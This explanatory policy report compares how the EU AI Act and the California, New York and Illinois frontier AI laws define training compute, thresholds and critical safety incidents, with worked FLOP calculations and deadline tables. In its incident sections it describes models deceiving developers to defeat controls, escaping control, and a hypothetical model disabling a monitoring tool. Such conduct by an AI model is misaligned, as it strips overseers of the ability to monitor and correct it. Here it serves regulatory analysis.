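# Common reporting baselines for AI compute and AI incidents across jurisdictions

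## What a common reporting baseline is

Governments have begun to regulate the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models based on how much computing went into training them and whether they have since played a part in a serious accident. The European Union's AI Act does this, as does California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York and Illinois have passed laws modeled on California's. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect many other governments to want a report when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

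Jurisdictions define AI compute and AI incidents differently. A developer that sells access to one model almost everywhere may have to report a different compute figure for it to each government. It may also have to describe one accident in several reports with different definitions and deadlines. From January 2027, a large developer will have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", the American state laws' term for a reportable accident, to New York and 15 days to report the same incident to California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

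Sources disagree on how much it costs developers to report differently in each jurisdiction. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) relays the view that it costs little, because the model is identical in every market, only the paperwork changes, and the expensive part is already done. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, takes the opposite view in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), warning that inconsistent state rules burden smaller firms most. His point applies less to New York's law, which covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Inconsistent reporting rules are probably harder on governments. A regulator who sees two figures for one model cannot tell whether the developer made a mistake or the definitions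 differ, and nobody can add up incidents across borders if each country counts different events.

A common reporting baseline consists of a base definition, a register of deviations from it, and rules for changing both. The base definition is the wording that several governments agree on for what developers must count or report. In the register, each government publishes a numbered list of the points where its own rule differs from that wording. The base definition applies wherever a government has listed nothing.

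### Compute, thresholds and incidents

To train a model, a computer works through a large body of data and adjusts the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine what the model produces. This work consists mostly of adding and multiplying numbers with a decimal point. Each addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it.

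People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a processor built for AI work that can carry out 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips a week at the same speed.

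A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53 sets one at 10^26 FLOP.

The word "incident" is less settled. *Name it to tame it*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes policy standards, broadly defines an incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that is only potentially harmful a hazard. Lawmakers have preferred narrower categories, such as the AI Act's "serious incident". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither the AI Act nor the California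 and New York laws define "incident" on its own.

A reporting trigger is the event or harm that makes an incident reportable, such as a death or the theft of a model's parameters. A reporting deadline is the time allowed for the report. A fifteen-day deadline is ambiguous unless the rule also sets when the period starts, which could be when the accident happens, when the developer learns of it, or when the developer concludes that its model caused it.

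### Why governments count compute

Training compute is a stand-in for how dangerous a model will be, which nobody can measure directly before the model exists. Heim and Koessler give the fullest case for using it. Researchers have found that a model's errors fall in a fairly regular way as its training compute rises, a pattern known as scaling laws, and fewer errors tend to go with greater capability. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts and calculate it before release, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing trade secrets. Since compute costs money, a high threshold excludes small firms. Heim and Koessler want training compute used only as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look.

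Critics doubt that the filter still catches the right models. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker has argued that the relationship between training compute and risk is neither stable nor steadily rising, and that training compute doesn't reflect how people use a model. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In Ansari's example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24 in a model that uses more compute when answering. The second model would fall below both the European and the Californian thresholds. But a model of GPT-4's level might make poor use of 100,000 times more compute when answering, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025).

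A fixed compute threshold also covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median projections of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Ansari still accepts thresholds as a preliminary screen, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Both would use compute to decide whom to examine, but not as the only test of safety. The dispute has limited bearing on a baseline, because a shared definition can make two governments' figures comparable without making training compute a better guide to danger. A shared definition also can't ensure that developers report their compute accurately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no independent technical way to check the compute a developer reports under either the AI Act or a since-revoked American executive order.

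### Four places where two rules can differ

A rule can select the developers who must report by company size, training cost, the model's test results or its number of users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these four approaches and advises choosing the one that fits the law's purpose. Two governments with identical definitions of an incident will still receive different reports if one requires them from every developer above a compute threshold and the other only from wealthy developers.

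A compute total depends on which parts of the work it includes. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run. The AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, also include fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and the making of synthetic data. A model whose pre-training used 9 × 10^24 FLOP would fall under the European threshold if only pre-training counted. If fine-tuning added 14 percent, the largest share Heim and Koessler knew of apart from one small robotics model, including it would raise the total to 1.026 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

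Heim and Koessler defended the narrow count partly because later training usually used only about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. That argument has weakened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from feedback on its own attempts, has become more important relative to pre-training.

No settled method for counting AI compute existed in 2025. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, knew of only two public sets of guidelines, one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the other a European Commission draft. Only the Commission's draft counted one large item, the compute used for a "teacher" model whose outputs a developer uses to train another model.

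Definitions of an incident differ mainly on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD and the AI Act require that it has. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes events that nearly caused harm. SB 53 covers one kind of event before anyone is hurt, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls and so raises the risk of catastrophe. Sidhu and colleagues add that definitions leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The answer can determine whether anyone reports it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that the AI Act and SB 53 assess incidents one at a time, so many small harms with a common cause may never trigger a report. By contrast, European rules for computer failures at financial firms require firms to group failures that share a root cause.

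Reporting deadlines differ most plainly between New York, which allows 72 hours, and California, which allows 15 days. The AI Act's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

**What the report contains.** Two governments may agree on everything else about a baseline and still require different fields in the report. Sidhu and colleagues identify the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap and propose a template to fill it. *Position* (2026) proposes standardised, versioned "nutrition labels" that cover a system's bias, energy use and data sources, while leaving national laws to set the limits.

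Bommasani and colleagues give a slightly different list of what a reporting system must specify. Their list omits the deadline and includes the bodies that receive the reports. A baseline can let each jurisdiction choose the recipients, because sending a report to a different office does not change its contents.

### Base definition, listed deviation and reconciliation

Suppose three towns tax flats by floor area and agree on a base definition: all the floor inside the outer walls, balconies excluded. Northtown does not want to tax attic space where nobody can stand, so it lists deviation N-1, which leaves out floor under a ceiling lower than 1.5 metres. Southtown wants to tax balconies and lists deviation S-1, which adds half their area. Westtown lists nothing. One owner has a flat of 80 square metres on the base definition, 6 of them under a low ceiling, with a balcony of 8 square metres.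 (Let the flat be movable, as an AI model is.) The owner measures once and fills in one sheet:

| Square metres | Northtown | Southtown | Westtown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area on the base definition | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| N-1: floor under a low ceiling | −6 | | |
| S-1: half the balcony | | +4 | |
| Area to report | 74 | 84 | 80 |

The sheet is a reconciliation that shows line by line how the figure under the base definition becomes the figure that one jurisdiction asks for. Anyone who sees 74 in one town's records and 84 in another's can trace the whole gap of 10 to two numbered lines. If a gap remains after those lines, somebody has made an error or is hiding something. Helping regulators find such gaps is a good part of the design's use.

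A register of deviations is informative only if it is complete, because a jurisdiction that lists no deviation is assumed to follow the baseline. If Westtown left out hallways without listing the deviation, the owner's sheet would be wrong and nobody would know why.

Compute figures can be reconciled in the same way because they are also sums of parts. A base figure might cover only pre-training, while one jurisdiction's deviation adds fine-tuning and another's adds teacher models. The developer would need to have recorded each part separately. Casper and colleagues propose that developers keep auditable, itemised accounts with a description, a calculation and a total for each activity.

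Incidents are harder to fit to a common baseline, because an event is either reportable or it isn't. A listed deviation changes a word or a condition ("also report near misses", "within 72 hours"), and the reconciliation lists the baseline or local clause that made the event reportable in each jurisdiction. At a summit in New Delhi, Elham Tabassi, formerly chief AI adviser at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, called for standardised definitions of incidents. Business Standard's *Global coordination, clear standards key as AI scales* (2026) reports her view that flexible standards could serve several regulatory regimes at once.

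### Three other designs

The simplest alternative is one rule for everyone, with no local departures. In the example of the three towns, Northtown would have had to tax its attics under such a rule. Schruers wants a consistent national standard of this kind for the United States. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a federal bill that would override some state rules on incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Internationally, about 400 scientists have called for a single body to set containment standards for AI systems with hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

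Under a minimum floor, every jurisdiction must require at least a set amount of reporting and may require more without saying how its rule differs. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, who spoke on the same panel as Schruers, argued for something close to a floor when he said Congress should match the strongest state protections rather than override them. An owner who knows only the floor knows the least that any town will count and has to read each town's bylaws for the rest. A floor also allows jurisdictions to require only more than the minimum, whereas a listed deviation may require less than the base definition, as Northtown's does.

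Under mutual recognition, each government keeps its own definitions and reporting rule but agrees to accept a report that a developer made under another government's rule. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) recommends such agreements so that a model approved in one market could enter others. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) describes a similar request from OpenAI, which urged California to treat the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models as one way to comply with the state's requirements. Recognition saves the developer a second report, but the report doesn't show how the figure would have differed under the accepting government's own rule. Sharing reports between governments is a still weaker arrangement. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that American states pass confidential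 safety reports to one another through an existing platform for financial regulators, which would spread the information without excusing anyone from a duty to report.

### What AI law has so far

No AI law known as of December 2026 uses the full design, a base definition with a numbered register of departures. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes the closest provisions, which are recognition clauses in American state laws. These let a state agency designate a federal rule as substantially equivalent to the state's own rule, or stricter. A developer may then file a declaration that it will follow the federal rule, and compliance with that rule counts as compliance with the state's. In California and New York the clause covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, while Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and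 outside audits. The clauses provide for states to recognise federal rules, not the reverse, and so far there is little to recognise. Tam notes in *United States* that the bills in Congress that would require incident reports have yet to become law.

The OECD has supplied something like a base definition, meant as a shared reference point for regulators. It deliberately left each jurisdiction free to choose which incidents to cover, but its announcement describes no register in which governments would record those choices. New York and California come closer to a common baseline in substance. Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version of New York's law adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the two states already share a base text. New York's 72-hour deadline is in effect a deviation from that text, which a developer finds by reading both statutes.

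## How the European Union counts training compute

The European Union has published detailed instructions for counting training compute, so its rule is a natural starting point for a base definition. The instructions are in an annex to the *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which the European Commission, the Union's executive body, released on 18 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Union's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, and it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

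### The 10^25 line and the duty to notify

The AI Act's rules for models cover "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks competently and be built into other companies' products. The heaviest duties fall on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

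A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do once the model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with test results showing that the model lags well behind the leaders. The developer bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe. It can also put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the class if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

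A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Developers usually learn this early because they reserve chips long before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate total compute before the main pre-training run. If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer must keep counting for as long as the model exists, because the Commission treats any later work by the same developer on the model as part of its lifecycle. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how the developer estimated it.

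Notice given before training may reveal little about risk, because no model exists yet to test. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research service, points out this drawback and proposes three notices: one three to four weeks before training, a more detailed one after it, and another when the model is final. Under the Act's two-week duty, providers normally give only the first.

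### The 10^23 line and the one-third rule

The Commission also had to decide which models count as general-purpose. Its indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or generate images or video from text. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the final text with the April 2025 consultation draft, which proposed 10^22 FLOP. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the condition about what the model can generate was also new.

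The Commission explained that universities and non-profit groups had trained several of the models behind the lower figure only for research. It replaced them with eight widely used models of roughly a billion parameters. Their estimated training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and only one is clearly below the new threshold. The criterion still covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cited a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation, of at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP when the guidelines appeared, and another 126 that might be above it.

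Exceptions are possible in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be unusually versatile.

The Commission treats a company that further trains someone else's model as the new "provider", the Act's term for the company legally responsible for a model, if the further training used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

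The substitute limit can change whether a company that modifies a model becomes a provider. Suppose the original model used 6 × 10^25 FLOP and another company uses 1 × 10^25 FLOP to train it further. The company doesn't become a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute, which is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original developer keeps its figure secret and the company can't estimate it, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The same training then makes the company the provider of a model with systemic risk, which it must report to the Commission. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the original provider may have to comply as well. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third for now and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

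"Training compute" also has two meanings in the guidelines. For a model without systemic risk, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Developers use the broader cumulative count for a model with systemic risk, or to determine whether a model has systemic risk. A common baseline that borrowed the European definition would have to specify which meaning applies.

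### What the cumulative count includes

As a general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gave examples of what to count because it decided that training methods change too quickly for a complete list to be feasible.

| Activity | In the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and any other training that updates the parameters | Yes |
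| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including data the developer throws away |
| Training models that the developer merges or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training a "parent" model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Testing the model, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave | No |
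| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Repeating intermediate calculations to save memory | No |

**Synthetic data** is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because developers may not be able to distinguish it from other public material. Erben and colleagues would leave out all synthetic data that another model could learn from. They argue that a company that makes its own data should not have a higher count than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals count it, which makes their position hard to adopt in Europe without changing the text.

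**Distillation** means training a model on the outputs of a teacher model, which the annex calls a "parent". The Commission's draft counted the compute used to train the teacher, as Casper and colleagues noted with approval, but the final annex excludes it. The annex doesn't exclude the compute the teacher uses to produce its outputs, which seems to count as private synthetic data. If a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and 10^24 FLOP to generate the student's training data, the student's total would rise by only 10^24 FLOP.

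**Merged models** combine the parameters of several trained models. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one larger model. They suggest counting only the largest component's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because combining models adds less capability than the sum of their compute implies. They concede that developers could exploit this rule to hide compute. The annex tells developers to include the compute behind the combined parameters, which points to the sum, 10^26 FLOP.

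**Reinforcement learning** does not appear by name in the annex. In this kind of training, a checker or a separate reward model scores the model's attempts at a problem, and the developer updates the parameters to favour the better ones. The updates clearly count. The attempts should count too under the general rule, since the model could not improve without them, though the annex would be clearer if it said so. The attempts can also use more compute than the updates. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues report that choosing one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on that move about 10^11, so counting only the updates would have left out more than 99 percent of the compute.

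### The two formulas

The Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One uses the hardware:

*C = N × L × H × U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran, in seconds, *H* is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and *U* is the average share of that peak that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

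The other method uses the design of the model:

*C ≈ 6 × P × D*

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the developer trained the model on. The formula multiplies by 6 because training on one token takes about six operations per parameter. Running the model forward takes about two, and working backward to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

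The shortcut is for large text models that use all their parameters on every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those. The shortcut also ignores the extra computation that long texts require, which usually makes little difference. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

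Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second if each number uses half as many bits, so *H* must be the speed for the number format the developer used.

The hardware method requires less confidential information, because a developer can describe its chips without revealing the model's design or the size of its dataset. Its weak point is utilisation, which Erben and colleagues put at 20 to 60 percent for language models. A developer who assumes 50 percent when the true figure is 40 percent overstates its compute by a quarter. The Commission assumed 50 percent for the two example models whose compute it estimated from hardware.

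Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The annex has no instruction for cases where the range includes a threshold.

### A worked training run

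Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on 20,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the hardware method gives:

20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The model has 500 billion parameters, all of them active, and the developer trains it on 20.7 trillion tokens. The design method gives:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2.07 × 10^13) = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

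At this rate the run passes 10^25 FLOP on its fifteenth day. The developer must notify the Commission much sooner, because it could have calculated the total when it reserved the chips.

The developer then spends 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. It also spent 2.5 × 10^25 generating synthetic data, which it keeps private. If the annex counts both, the cumulative total is 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP, which the developer would report as 1.1 × 10^26. Other published definitions give lower totals for the same model:

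| 10^25 FLOP | Pre-training only | Erben and colleagues | Commission's annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Private synthetic data | | | 2.5 |
| Total | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.7 |

Heim and Koessler defended the narrowest count in 2024. The Commission's total is 1.7 times as large, although the counts use the same formula and contain no errors. If the developer published its synthetic data, the Commission's total would also fall to 8.2 × 10^25.

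None of this affects the developer's duties in Europe, because every total is far above 10^25. The choice matters much more near California's threshold of 10^26. The Commission's 30 percent margin on a reported 1.1 × 10^26 gives a range of 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26, which includes that threshold.

### The complaint that no standard method exists

Erben and colleagues agree that "no standardised methodology exists" for measuring training compute across different designs and training methods. They are outside experts who relied partly on informal conversations with AI company employees. They build on the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines but say these need additions to cover *cumulative* compute in the European sense.

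The complaint has some merit even for a simple pre-training run. Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas on 23 models and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, with wide variation. The Commission's margin covers a gap of that size only if the developer reports the higher estimate. If one method gives 6.2 × 10^25 and the other 8.7 × 10^25, the range around the lower figure stops at 8.1 × 10^25, short of the other estimate, while the range around the higher figure just reaches the lower one.

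The Commission lets developers choose one method, but the paper proposes requiring them to report both estimates and comparing the geometric mean with the threshold. For this pair, the geometric mean would be 7.3 × 10^25. The paper's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference here. A large gap between the two estimates would also alert the regulator to a mistake or to missing compute. Reporting both is more work, but a developer that can afford a run of this size almost certainly has the records.

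In the worked example, the three totals in the table differ because they include different things, so agreeing on one formula would leave most of the disagreement in place. A shared definition would have to specify what to include, and the choice of formula could then go in a technical appendix.

### The annex and seven accounting principles

Casper and colleagues proposed seven principles for counting the cost and compute of AI models. They wanted rules that are hard to game, that do not punish developers for safety work, and that companies can apply consistently across jurisdictions. They compared their principles with the Commission's draft guidelines, and the table compares them with the final ones.

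| Principle | The Commission's final guidelines |
|---|---|
| 1. Count everything the developer spends on the way to the final system | Partly: discarded synthetic data counts, but teacher models, reward models and failed experiments do not |
| 2. Leave out open resources that already existed | Partly: public synthetic data is out, but existing parameters are in |
| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | Partly: safety tests are out, but safety training is in |
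| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Yes, within 30 percent |
| 5. Require an itemised report | No: one total and a description of the method |
| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | No: the presumption depends on compute alone |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | Partly: reviews when necessary, with no timetable |

The two approaches conflict most over what a developer may omit. Casper and colleagues warn that leaving out teacher models, discarded work and repeated calculations gives developers ways to lower the figure. The Commission's exclusions are easier to apply, because a developer knows which chips trained the final model but often can't tell which of its earlier experiments made that training possible.

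How open resources are counted can change a model's legal class. Suppose a company takes a freely available model that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and spends another 3 × 10^24 FLOP training it further. The company becomes a provider because it has used more than a third of the original training compute. Under the annex's wording, the original compute also counts, and the total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP puts the new model over the systemic-risk threshold. Casper and colleagues would count only the 3 × 10^24 FLOP, unless the company had itself recently released the starting model. Without that exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model to exclude most of its compute from the count.

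Casper and colleagues want to exempt safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, from the compute count if the developer can justify the exemption. Erben and colleagues oppose such exemptions because safety techniques can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. The Commission's rule is closer to Erben and colleagues' position, since it counts anything that updates the parameters. So far an exemption would change the total little, because fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the compute used in pre-training.

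The most serious gap for a common baseline is that developers don't have to itemise the compute they report. In the worked example, the Commission would receive the figure 1.1 × 10^26 and a description of the method. A government that doesn't count synthetic data could not calculate its own figure of 8.2 × 10^25 from this, because the notification need not give a separate figure for the 2.5 × 10^25 used to generate that data. The developer might not have that number either. Erben and colleagues point out that chip records show how much compute a cluster used but not which technique used it, unless the developer runs each activity on separate hardware. Otherwise the developer has to calculate each part from the model's design.

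### Changes in 2026

The Union amended the AI Act in 2026 but did not change its compute rules. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July and mainly gives companies more time to meet the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring. It doesn't suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes changes that include new bans and simpler product rules, but none to how compute is counted.

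Enforcement did change on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to investigate developers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An undercount that hides a model from the Commission can now lead to a fine. Developers of models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

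In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, which lets it adjust details of a law without passing a new one.

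Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, so that it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that the present threshold also covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their case is reasonable, but a higher threshold would make the definition of training compute matter far more. The model in the worked example would be over 10^26 FLOP by the Commission's count but under it by theirs.

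## One compute threshold and one incident definition in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier" models, the general-purpose AI models trained with the most computing power. All three laws use the same compute threshold and the same definition of a reportable incident. They match because legislators in New York and Illinois copied California's wording, not because a treaty or standards body arranged it. The threshold comes from a federal order that has since been revoked. The three laws are the closest thing in AI regulation to a shared base definition, although no state lists where its law departs from it.

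### Where the 10^26 figure came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York and Illinois later adopted it too. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois figure directly to the order.

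The federal government has not set a new compute threshold. A later order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much compute brings a model into it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The same summary puts only a handful of models above 10^26 FLOP today and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

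### The three texts side by side

The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same | Same |
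| What counts | Original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Same | Same |
| "Large" developer | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates | Same | Same |
| Who must report incidents | Every frontier developer, large or not | Same | Same |
| Incident: access to, or theft or alteration of, model parameters | If it results in death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
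| Incident: catastrophic risk comes true | If harm results | Same | Same |
| Incident: loss of control of a model | If it causes death or bodily injury | Same | Same |
| Incident: model deceives its developer to defeat controls | If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test meant to provoke it | Same | Same |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
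| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Contents | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use of the model | Same | Same form, though the reporting duty itself lists only the first three |
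| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Frontier developers must report incidents whatever their revenue, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue. The laws also reserve their most extensive duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for these large developers. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars and has little revenue would have to report an incident to New York within 72 hours, though the act sets no fine if it fails to do so.

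None of the three laws requires a developer to state its training compute. The developer determines whether it has crossed the threshold. When it releases a model, it must publish the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer, but not the compute. The incident form doesn't include it either. So the states define compute the same way but don't yet have figures to compare, whereas the European Commission receives an estimate to two significant figures. New York could change this without a new statute, because its office may adopt rules that require additional reporting.

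Sources give different dates for when Illinois developers must start reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the duty among those beginning on 1 January 2028, while a summary by Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments, gives 1 January 2027. The statute supports the earlier date, since it applies the 2028 date to the safety framework and outside audits but not to incident reports.

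### What counts as a critical safety incident

Two of the four kinds of incident depend on the term "catastrophic risk". All three states define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

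Under this definition, a developer must report an incident in which a model escapes the developer's control and someone breaks an arm as a result. If the escaped model instead causes $900 million of damage and hurts nobody, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, because "loss of control" requires death or injury and the damage is below the $1 billion threshold in the catastrophic-risk definition. Whether that threshold applies is arguable, since the incident definition refers only to "harm" from a catastrophic risk that has come true and sets no amount of its own, but the natural reading is that the risk has not come true until the harm is that large.

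Developers also wouldn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's complete parameters until somebody died or was hurt as a result. The deception clause requires no harm, but its last condition leaves a good deal to the developer's judgement. Two developers whose models switched off the same monitoring tool could disagree about whether this showed a "materially increased" risk.

The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 use a second, wider definition of "critical safety incident". It covers general-purpose foundation models of any size and includes unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in lost or damaged property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't widen what developers must report. Because the statute defines the term in two ways, a shared baseline would need to cite the section as well as the term.

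### When the deadline starts

The starting points of the 15-day and 72-hour deadlines are harder to compare than their lengths. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an engineer notices that a frontier model has disabled one of the tools that monitor it. By 4 March the company knows enough to reasonably believe that the model deceived its developer in the way the laws describe. On 12 March an internal committee formally decides that it did.

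| State | Counting from | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Reasonable belief, 4 March | 7 March |
| New York | Reasonable belief, 4 March | 7 March |
| New York | Determination, 12 March | 15 March |
| California | First sighting, 1 March | 16 March |
| California | Determination, 12 March | 27 March |

New York's statute gives two starting points for the reporting deadline, joined by "or", with no rule for choosing between them. A cautious developer would use the earlier date. Illinois avoided the problem by keeping only reasonable belief as the starting point. California counts from "discovering the critical safety incident", which could mean discovering the event or discovering that it qualifies. An analysis for the California State Assembly loosely described the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself.

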